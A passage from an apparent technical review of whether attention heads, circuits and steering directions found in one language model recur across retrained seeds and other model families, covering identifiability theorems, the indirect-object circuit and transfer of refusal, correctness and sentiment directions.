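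| Wolfram and Schein | 24 language models | Overlap of nearest neighbours | Little difference by depth | Little difference by depth |
| Lan and colleagues | Language models of different sizes | SVCCA on paired SAE features | Middle layers | Earliest layers |

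## Explanations for the low agreement in the middle

In retrained language models, attention heads match worst at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.8, while comparisons of whole layers between seeds find that agreement either declines towards the output or changes little. A good explanation should account for both results. The three main candidates are that the ends of the network are tied to things all runs share, that the runs differ only by symmetries such as the order of heads, and that the middle layers can divide the same work in many ways. All three are compatible with Bali and colleagues' link between unstable heads and large query weights, and with the possibility that correcting for chance matches would remove part of the dip in head agreement.

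### A shared input and a shared target

Runs that differ only in their seed receive the same input tokens and learn to predict the same next tokens. Layers near the input or output are only a few steps from what the runs share, so they may differ less between runs than the middle layers do. If this explains the low agreement in the middle, agreement should be high near the input, fall towards the middle and rise again near the output.

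There is a theorem about the output end. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that score each possible next token y by the dot product of an output vector g(y) with the final vector f(x) that the model computes from the text x:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

GPT-2 and most other language models have this form. Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text. The ratio of the probabilities of any two tokens, a and b, is then also the same in both. Taking logarithms removes the sum in the denominator and leaves

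$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^{\top}f(x)=\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^{\top}f'(x)$$

where the primes mark the second model. If the final vector has M numbers, M such pairs of tokens give M equations. Put the differences between output vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L′, and the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) is a fixed linear transformation of f(x), whatever the text. Identical predictions therefore force the final vectors to match up to a linear map.

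The theorem requires enough tokens with sufficiently varied output vectors to make the matrices invertible. GPT-2 small easily meets this condition, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. The requirement that the predictions be exactly equal is more restrictive, and the result covers only the vector just before the output layer.

Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. SVCCA similarity between the models was much higher at the last layer than at any of the three earlier layers they tested. This result fits the theorem, but the models differ in size as well as seed, and three earlier layers are too few to locate a dip in similarity.

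However, when Ren and colleagues compared whole layers of BERT, they found the least agreement in the last layer. This may not contradict the theorem. BERT learns to predict only the words hidden during training, and it has an extra nonlinear step between its last layer and its output vectors. Ren and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, including many whose vectors the training target hardly constrains. The theorem can also fail to apply to image classifiers, because they often have fewer classes than dimensions.

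Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the idea to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, their activations at an earlier layer must match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

Here c and Δ don't depend on the model, and 1 + L is the largest factor by which the later layers can locally stretch or shrink distances. If each layer can change distances by up to 10%, the square root is 0.46 one layer from the output, 1.46 six layers away and 2.97 twelve layers away, so the guarantee is weaker for layers further from the output.

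A weaker guarantee doesn't mean that the layers differ more. The bound also keeps loosening toward the input, so it can't by itself explain why agreement is lowest in the middle. The higher agreement in the early layers has to come from the shared tokens, whose effect this theorem doesn't cover. An informal argument for that effect is that a first-layer head can only combine information about individual tokens and their positions, so it has fewer options than a head in layer 5.

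### When predictions only nearly agree

Real training runs never make exactly the same predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map can match their final vectors.

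In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the output vectors are arrows of equal length arranged around a circle, and the model predicts the token whose arrow is closest in direction to its final vector. In the second model, the arrows swap places and the final vectors move with them. Both models still give the same token the highest probability for every text, but each token has new neighbours, and the arrows can be shuffled in a way that no linear map can undo. Lengthening the arrows raises the probability of the top token in both models, so the small probabilities of neighbouring tokens, where the models disagree, shrink towards zero. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their final vectors never exceeded 0.001.

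Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer. In two runs with almost the same test loss, images of trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. However, a two-dimensional layer makes such chance differences likely, and in the study's synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations across runs.

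Another measure of distance gives a useful guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They proved that when two models' logits are close on average, their final vectors are close to linear transformations of each other. They also proved that the squared logit distance is at most

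$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times \mathrm{KL}$$

if neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 would guarantee almost nothing. Language models train on a loss closely related to KL divergence, so similar losses don't imply similar final layers.

How close, then, do the predictions of different seeds get? Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between five seeds of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found four phases:

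1. Until about step 16, all runs give nearly equal probability to every token.
2. From step 16 to 256, they rapidly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they rapidly diverge as they start to use context, though each run's own predictions keep improving.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

The smallest models hardly reconverge, and finish training about as far apart as they started. The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. Agreement between seeds is high for common words and function words such as "the", but for rare words it is lower at the end of training than before training began.

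So the output only weakly constrains the last layers of small models, and Bali and colleagues' models are small. Their 8-layer models were also trained on only about as much text as Pythia processes in its first 1,000 steps, though over many more steps. At step 1,000, Pythia is in the middle of the diverging phase. If the shared target does make the last layers similar across runs, heads in those layers should match better in larger models and on function words. One could test both predictions with the existing Pythia seeds.

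Nelson and colleagues aligned the representations of two Pythia-160M runs. The average error, as a share of the diameter of the set of activations, was 22% after the best reordering of coordinates, 15% after the best rotation and 13% after the best linear map. They describe the linear alignment as excellent, but the error would be zero if the exact theorem applied.

A shared input and target therefore plausibly explain agreement in the first and last layers, but not why attention heads show a clear dip in the middle when stitching finds little change with depth. This explanation also applies less to models from different developers, which often split text into different tokens, so there is less reason to expect their first and last layers to agree more than their middle ones. That may be why comparisons between model families find similar agreement at all depths or greater agreement in the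 high-dimensional middle layers.

### Symmetry

Two runs may look different only because their heads are in a different order or their residual streams use different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. The main test uses nine seeds of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained an SAE on one seed and applied it to the residual streams of the others. From the third layer on, the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann rotated each stream to fit the first seed's, with one rotation per seed pair and layer, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. It did best in the middle layers and worst at the input.

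This is good evidence that streams from different seeds have similar main directions of variance after a rotation, but weaker evidence that they contain the same features. In a separate small model trained on bracket sequences, McCann's SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations. A high score may therefore mean only that the main directions of variance line up. When McCann compared how strongly individual SAE features responded to the same tokens in two Pythia seeds, the correlation averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, compared with almost zero before.

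McCann also concludes that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones, because they are as far from no rotation as random rotations would be. But that distance is a poor guide to how much the meaningful activations have rotated. Between two stages of a single run of the bracket model, the fitted rotation at the input was 10.4 from no rotation, compared with about 11.3 for a random rotation. Yet an SAE from the earlier stage explained at least 90% of the variance at the later stage without any rotation applied, so most of the fitted rotation must have been in directions that the activations barely use.

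McCann found that SAE feature directions from different Pythia seeds matched at an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers before any rotation to align them, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations. If the streams were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The high match may arise because the SAEs started from the same random weights and kept much of their initial directions.

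Symmetry alone doesn't explain why agreement dips in the middle layers, whatever the exact form of the rotation. Heads can change places in any layer, and a layer with 8 heads has 40,320 equivalent orderings at any depth. A rotation of the residual stream has to be the same at every depth to leave the model's computation unchanged, because all layers read from and add to one stream. If symmetry were the only cause of disagreement, a measure that ignored it would understate agreement in every layer, and a measure that allowed for it would find high agreement throughout the model.

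Bali and colleagues' stability score ignores the order of heads, and attention patterns don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Differences in head order or coordinates therefore can't explain the dip in the middle layers.

Copies of McCann's small model also differ in ways that symmetry doesn't explain. The model has two layers and about 104,000 parameters. McCann trained four more copies with their input and output weights fixed at the original's values. Three had almost the same outputs as the original, with KL divergences of 0.00005 or less, and the fourth was close. McCann then searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that best aligned each copy's weights with the original's, but large gaps remained. The effects of removing each of ten components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between copies. With ten points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically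 significant, and a better search might have found a closer alignment. Still, the result suggests that models with the same input and output weights and nearly the same outputs can differ in which components affect those outputs most.

### Division of labour

Later layers mainly take the running total in the residual stream as input, and several layers could produce the same total in many ways. If the first and last layers perform particular functions that no other layer can, the middle layers have more room to vary between training runs than the layers at the ends.

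Studies that delete or reorder layers support the idea that the first and last layers differ from the rest. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping the layers in between did less harm than deleting them, so their exact order matters less than their presence. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let a model act like an ensemble of shallower networks, none of which is indispensable. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, also found that middle layers are fairly uniform, and that on some tasks models can skip them, run them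 in a different order or run them in parallel.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two ways layers can be interchangeable. Replacing one layer with a copy of another tests whether they do the same job, while having the two trade places tests whether their order matters. Garcia tried replacement on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium. Layers 3 to 12 of 24 could replace each other with little effect on the output, but the first layer could not replace even its neighbour. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests identified different layers as safe to remove. Division of labour mainly requires that order matters little, and doesn't require any two layers to do the same job.

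Middle layers also contribute substantially to a model's predictions. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped each layer except the first and last, one at a time, in six runs of Pythia-160M. At the end of training, this changed the model's top prediction for 37% of tokens on average, up from 29% a tenth of the way through. In OLMo-2 7B, a larger model, the figure fell from about 15% to 13%.

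These studies also don't agree on where the tolerant layers are. Garcia's replaceable layers are in the first half of GPT-2 medium. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that in a 36-layer model, skipping layers stops being harmful only after layer 25. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half refine the current prediction mostly independently of one another. If division of labour causes the dip in head stability, tolerance to reordering and low stability should occur in the same layers of the same model. These studies don't test that. Tao and colleagues had the six seeds needed for a comparison, but their depth profile averages over them.

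### The same total from different layers

The middle layers' individual contributions can differ between runs even when their sum is the same. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream holds (6, 2) when it reaches three middle layers in both runs, and those layers must together add (4, 2).

| | Run A adds | Run B adds | Stream in A | Stream in B | Cosine of additions | Cosine of streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
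| Layer 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (9, 2) | (7, 3) | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (10, 4) | (9, 3) | 0.45 | 0.998 |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (10, 4) | (10, 4) | undefined | 1 |

The two runs' streams are always similar and end up identical, even though no layer adds the same thing in both. Deleting layer 3 would leave run A's stream unchanged but would remove (1, 1) from run B's, so a researcher who studied only run A would call layer 3 redundant, and that conclusion wouldn't hold for run B.

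With K layers and d dimensions, all but one of the layers can add anything, and the remaining layer adds whatever is needed to reach the total. That leaves (K − 1)d numbers free, or four in this example. A deeper model has more middle layers to split the total among, which fits Bali and colleagues' finding that deeper models have a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. The heads within a layer can split its output in the same way, because the layer adds up their outputs too.

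This could explain why individual heads are unstable across training runs while the residual stream is stable. The head scores compare single components, while CKA and stitching compare the whole residual stream, which also includes everything earlier layers added.

For now this is a hypothesis. Real layers respond to the stream instead of adding fixed vectors, so a different addition in layer 1 changes what layer 2 does. The same division also has to work for every text, which rules out most of the splits available for a single vector. Attention patterns would differ between runs only if a different division of labour required reading from different positions. The example also can't explain the steady decline that Ren and colleagues found in BERT, because in the example the streams come back together.

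Some evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. In Xu's experiment, the heads that recalled a secret code were at different depths in different runs, which reordering heads within a layer can't explain. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. For each head, they estimated how small changes to its weights would affect the prediction of different tokens. The seeds used different heads for induction, but maps of these sensitivities had a strikingly similar layout in all four. Division of labour predicts roughly this pattern, but head reordering could also produce it. The model also has no middle layers, and the similarity between the maps is partly a visual judgement.

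### An experiment to separate the explanations

Bali and colleagues' 8-layer models would be good for testing all three explanations, since they have 50 seeds per configuration and public weights. One would record both the residual stream and what each layer adds to it, on the same texts in two runs, then fit a single rotation, for instance at layer 4, and use it at every depth. Fitting a separate rotation for each layer, as in McCann's test, would allow more freedom than the symmetry does.

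Let Dₗ be the difference between what layer ℓ adds in the two runs after this rotation. For a short stretch of neighbouring layers, one could calculate

$$q=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{\ell}D_\ell\big\rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell}\lVert D_\ell\rVert^2}$$

averaging the top and the bottom over many tokens. If the layers' differences are unrelated, q is about 1. If one layer makes up for another, q falls towards 0. In the worked example, the differences are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), which add up to zero, so q is 0. Simply checking whether totals match better than single layers wouldn't be enough, because adding up several noisy but related vectors makes them look more alike anyway.

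| Explanation | What single layers add | The stream | q in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared input and target | Differs most in the middle | Differs most in the middle | About 1 |
| Symmetry | Matches at every depth | Matches at every depth | Not informative, as differences are tiny |
| Division of labour | Differs most in the middle | Matches fairly well throughout | Well below 1 |

The stretch of low agreement in the middle should be only two or three layers long. If the runs agree at both ends of the network, the differences across all the layers have to cancel out, whatever their cause.

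More than one explanation could be right. Layers might be free to divide their work differently only because the two ends of the network fix the total. A team could test how much the shared target contributes by training new seeds that must also predict the next token from layer 4, which would give that layer its own target. If distance from the target is the main cause of the dip in agreement, heads around layer 4 would become about as stable as those near the output. If division of labour is the main cause, layers 2 and 3 could still split their work in different ways, as could layers 5 to 7, so the dip would become two smaller ones.

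## Circuits found in one model and looked for in another

If training runs can divide the same work among different heads, a circuit described as a list of heads may be correct for only one run. But most circuit claims also cover what the heads do, how they depend on each other and roughly how deep in the model they are. Some of this may hold in a retrained model even if the list doesn't.

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small uses it for the task that He and colleagues tested, indirect-object identification, in which "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The circuit has 26 heads, and its main parts work in three steps:

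1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John". They detect the repetition and pass on the position of the first "John".
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, and the gap between the two names' scores was still 87% of its usual size.

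### What can correspond

Trott calls the five ways in which circuits in different models can match "axes of correspondence":

| Axis | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job that components do, wherever they are | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | These heads are in the last third of both models |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which components appear | They appear after about 5 billion tokens in both |
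| Relational | The connections to other components | In both, S-inhibition heads control where they attend |
| Configurational | The region of weight or activation space | Their weights lie in similar regions in both |

Trott treats only the functional match as necessary for calling two circuits the same. The other axes add information, and matching on several makes a coincidence less likely. An algorithm is a set of jobs and the way each feeds the next, so it combines the first and fourth axes. The list leaves out the model's behaviour because two models can both answer "Mary" without matching on any axis.

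### The same algorithm with different parts

The group-operation networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained are a clear historical example of an algorithm that recurs while its parts vary. To combine two elements a and b, such a network represents each one as a matrix ρ and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores every possible answer c by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

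where tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. Several different sets of matrices can do this job, and a network may use one set or add up the scores from several.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds on the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Most networks learned two sets of matrices, typically the same two, but some learned other sets or more than two. No network learned the six-dimensional set. The choice of matrices is partly predictable across runs.

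No such exact formula exists for indirect objects in a language model, so the tests are less direct. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. They identified the indirect-object circuit in the finished Pythia-160M, then checked whether its steps mattered as much at earlier checkpoints and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they disturbed the connection from one group of heads to its target, measured the effect on the answer, and divided that effect by the effect of disturbing every head that could influence the same target.

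Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. But the heads performing each role changed. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model kept its ability.

This is good evidence that the main steps persist when the heads performing them change. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stays the same, because with a ratio of 50%, other heads could contribute just as much by other means. Tigges and colleagues studied one run of each size, all from one model family, so they didn't test whether the algorithm recurs across seeds.

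The circuits also differ in some ways between models. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in larger Pythia models do. Both GPT-2 small and Pythia have heads that lower the scores of names they attend to, but these heads play different parts in the task. They work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mostly lower the score of the wrong name.

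### Timing and location across seeds

The previous-token heads that Trott studied appeared at almost the same time in every Pythia seed, but the layer varied. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found much the same for heads that may help a model work out which sense of a word is meant. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the word "marinated" shows that the lamb is food, whereas "friendly" would show that it is an animal. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, two heads in layer 3 attend strongly from "lamb" to the word before it.

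To test whether these heads matter, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's vectors for "lamb" in two different sentences, and checked how well such distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. The predictions were worse with these two heads' attention disabled than with two other heads in the same layer disabled.

They then repeated the attention analysis on the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M, at all 154 saved checkpoints. In each seed, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the predictions of people's ratings improved at similar times. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

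These results may be about previous-token heads rather than word-sense heads. In the sentences used to test the seeds, the disambiguating word always comes just before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb" in the original model, the head that had attended most to "friendly" mainly attended to "of". The previous-token heads that Trott found in the Pythia-14M seeds also tend to be in layer 3 or 4, and they appear at about the same time. Rivière and Trott didn't repeat the "sort of" test or disable any heads in the other seeds, so it isn't clear that anything more specific than a previous-token head recurred.

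Layers 3 and 4 are at relative depths of 0.5 and 0.67 in this model, so "near the middle" is an accurate description for every seed. Relative depth is less predictable between model designs. Xu found the strongest previous-token head at a relative depth of 0.58 in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, 0.33 in Pythia-160M and 0.25 in Pythia-410M.

Xu concludes from the secret-code experiment that two training runs use the same four first-layer heads, which would be surprising. After finding four heads that mattered in one run, Xu removed the heads with the same numbers from the other, and accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. A likelier explanation is that removing any four first-layer heads would have harmed the second run. Xu's control for that run removed random heads only from late layers, so it can't rule this out.

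### Other model families

Runs from different developers are a harder test. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the kinds of heads in the indirect-object circuit in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and recorded the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

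| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90% before) | OLMo 1B (88% before) | OLMoE 1B-7B (59% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that a different kind of head is the main cause of the behaviour in each model. The models respond differently to damage, but this doesn't establish that they use different algorithms. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small, the gap between the names' scores fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Name movers would therefore look unimportant by Xu's test even in the model where Wang and colleagues discovered them.

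Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B. Removing the name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy to 38% and made the model slightly prefer the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues, who measured effects along particular connections, found that name movers were important across a range of Pythia sizes, including 1B.

Selecting heads by attention pattern is also risky. In OLMoE, three of the five supposed S-inhibition heads are in layer 13, while all five name movers are in layer 12 or earlier. A head can't influence an earlier layer, so these three can't affect the name movers. They attend as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do, but they don't connect to other heads in the same way.

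Xu ran similar tests on three more tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model matched in both the main kind of head and the size of its effect. This overstates the variety, since effect sizes are rarely equal. Previous-token heads were the main kind in five of the 12. On a task that asks which city a named person lives in, removing these heads lowered OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38.

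### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two models can also appear to differ because each contains several circuits that would pass the same tests. Suppose both models have circuits C and D, and either is enough to produce the answer. If a search finds C in one model and D in the other, a researcher would report a difference even though both models have both circuits.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. It found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

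*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the correct answer is Scar. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they have when the question is just who the main character is, and the model then preferred "Simba". This kind of switch worked for 28 of 32 combinations of question and model, and never with 12 random neurons.

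Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preferred answer. This was more common when the model initially preferred the right answer only slightly. The experiment is small, but it probably undercounts the alternatives because it considered only 12 neurons at a time.

How much this matters for comparing models depends on whether different circuits compute different things. Bayat Makou and Niu (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a sequence of tokens, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but circuits for common tokens largely worked on rare ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit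 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for one variant of a task, including indirect-object identification, often fail on another variant in the same model. A fair comparison between two models should therefore use the same sentences in both and first measure how much circuits differ within each model.

Overlap between circuits can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task. Some components may be needed for everything. Yavuz found an example among neurons in a test on capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, and the same neurons mattered for new questions. But swapping in their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect,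 so they seem to supply nearly the same signal whatever the city.

### The indirect-object circuit after retraining

The table separates the claims about GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit that one would expect to hold after retraining with a new seed from those that one wouldn't. "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both heads and layers numbered from 0.

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Likely to survive a new seed? | Tests so far |
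|---|---|---|
| It prefers the right name | Yes | He and colleagues: also true of five other seeds of this design |
| It detects the repeated name, avoids it and copies the other | Probably | Tigges and colleagues: holds across Pythia sizes; not tested across seeds |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Probably | As above |
| Some heads lower the right name's lead | Uncertain | Similar heads help in Pythia; not tested across seeds |
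| Name movers are in layers 9 and 10 | Only roughly | Not tested across seeds |
| Three heads are needed to carry the answer | No | He and colleagues: the five other seeds needed fewer |
| The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | No | No test needed, as the order of heads is arbitrary |

Only two of the seven claims have had a direct test across seeds of this design, and neither of those is about the algorithm.

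If the training text changes too, a model may not even show the same behaviour. Xu reports that "GPT-2 124M" prefers the right name only 57% of the time, close to chance, and concludes that GPT-2 small can't do the task. This contradicts the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. Xu probably tested a different model, since the companion paper on the secret-code experiment lists a "GPT-2 124M" trained on FineWeb, a newer collection of web text. If so, a model of the same design can lack the ability altogether, leaving no circuit to look for.

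Any model that uses the same algorithm should run its steps in the same order, because S-inhibition heads have to come before the name movers they steer. The heads' exact layers are less certain. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are at relative depths of 0.67 to 0.75, within the range where attention heads match least well between runs, and the name movers are at 0.83 to 0.92. If the stability scores are a good guide, S-inhibition heads should be harder to match across seeds than name movers.

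Wang and colleagues suspect that backup name movers result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. One could test this by training models from several seeds with dropout and several without.

When a retrained model seems to lack part of a circuit, the original description of that circuit may have been incomplete. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. In the worst case, the discrepancy was 87% of the original gap between the names' scores. A fair test would look for the known parts in the new model and also search it from scratch.

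### Models with several seeds

For most large models, developers release only one trained copy, so outsiders can't check whether a circuit recurs in another. Trott replies that this makes generalisation hard to study but no less important. The released models also aren't a representative sample of possible models, because developers choose what to train for research or commercial reasons. Trott notes that a study needn't cover every axis. For example, comparing the positions of heads doesn't require intermediate checkpoints.

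Another objection is that automated methods could soon find circuits in each new model so easily that nobody would need to carry findings over from other models. Trott answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits are alike. The work on non-unique circuits strengthens this answer, since an automated search can return different circuits for the same model.

Several sets of open models already allow direct tests. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, making ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-70M doesn't learn the indirect-object task, but Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M do. The 20 runs at those two sizes would be enough to repeat the analysis by Tigges and colleagues across seeds.

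Ten seeds per size still leave a good deal of uncertainty. If a claim holds in all n seeds tested, the share of all possible seeds for which it holds is, with 95% confidence, at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 55% for five seeds, 74% for ten and 94% for 50, the number of copies Bali and colleagues trained for most of their configurations. But a single clear failure refutes the claim that every run has the circuit.

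When a large model has been trained only once, researchers can at least check whether a circuit survives further training. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model when its training text changed from FineWeb to OpenWebText. The same five heads met the threshold for induction heads before and after about half a billion tokens of the new text. Heads did change roles over the much longer training that Tigges and colleagues studied. A list of heads may therefore remain accurate after a short update but would need rechecking after a long one.

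## Directions and probes carried from one model to another

Retrained models often do the same task with different attention heads, but many interpretability findings are about directions in the residual stream rather than particular heads. One example is the direction along which a model's activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones. Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its residual stream, then observe how its behaviour changes. They can also use a direction as a probe, taking its dot product with an activation to get a score, for example of how positive a review is.

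Researchers can't copy a direction directly from one model to another, because the two residual streams use different coordinates and often have different numbers of dimensions. But they can fit a map between the streams and use it to convert the direction. If the converted direction works in the second model, the two models have something in common, even if their attention heads don't match.

### Fitting a map and measuring recovery

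Researchers start by running both models on the same prompts, which need no labels, and recording the residual stream at the last token in a chosen layer of each model. Let X hold the source model's activations, with one row per prompt, and Y the target model's, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

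The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large entries in W, which keeps the map from fitting noise when the activations have thousands of dimensions.

If the source's direction δ is the difference between its average activations for two kinds of prompt, the carried direction is δW. Researchers compare its effect with that of the target's own direction, computed the same way from the target's activations. They also try random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model does.

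Recovery is the share of the target's own effect that the carried direction reproduces:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0}$$

where E₀ is the result without any direction. If a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, 82% when steered with its own direction and 42% with a carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. Recovery can exceed 100% if the carried direction works better than the target's own, and it is unreliable if the target's own direction has little effect.

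### Three tools in 11 models

The largest test is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried three tools between all 110 ordered pairs:

- **A refusal direction:** the average activation for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Its effect is the share of 64 other harmless requests that the steered model refuses.
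- **A correctness direction:** the activation for the right answer to a multiple-choice question minus the average for the wrong answers, averaged over 50 questions. It selects the answer whose activation lies furthest along it. The tests were ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).
- **A sentiment probe:** the difference between average activations for positive and negative film reviews.

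They carried the refusal direction at a relative depth of 0.5, or 0.75 when the target was Qwen2.5-72B. They carried the other two tools at 0.75 for every target. The basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Other maps also used unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on, which for the refusal direction were harmful and harmless requests. The first three columns of results show recovery, and the last shows accuracy. The targets' own sentiment probes had an accuracy of 89.5%.

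| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts of the tool's kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

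The negative figures arise because E₀ for correctness is the model's accuracy when it answers normally. Choosing answers with a useless direction amounts to choosing at random, which is much less accurate.

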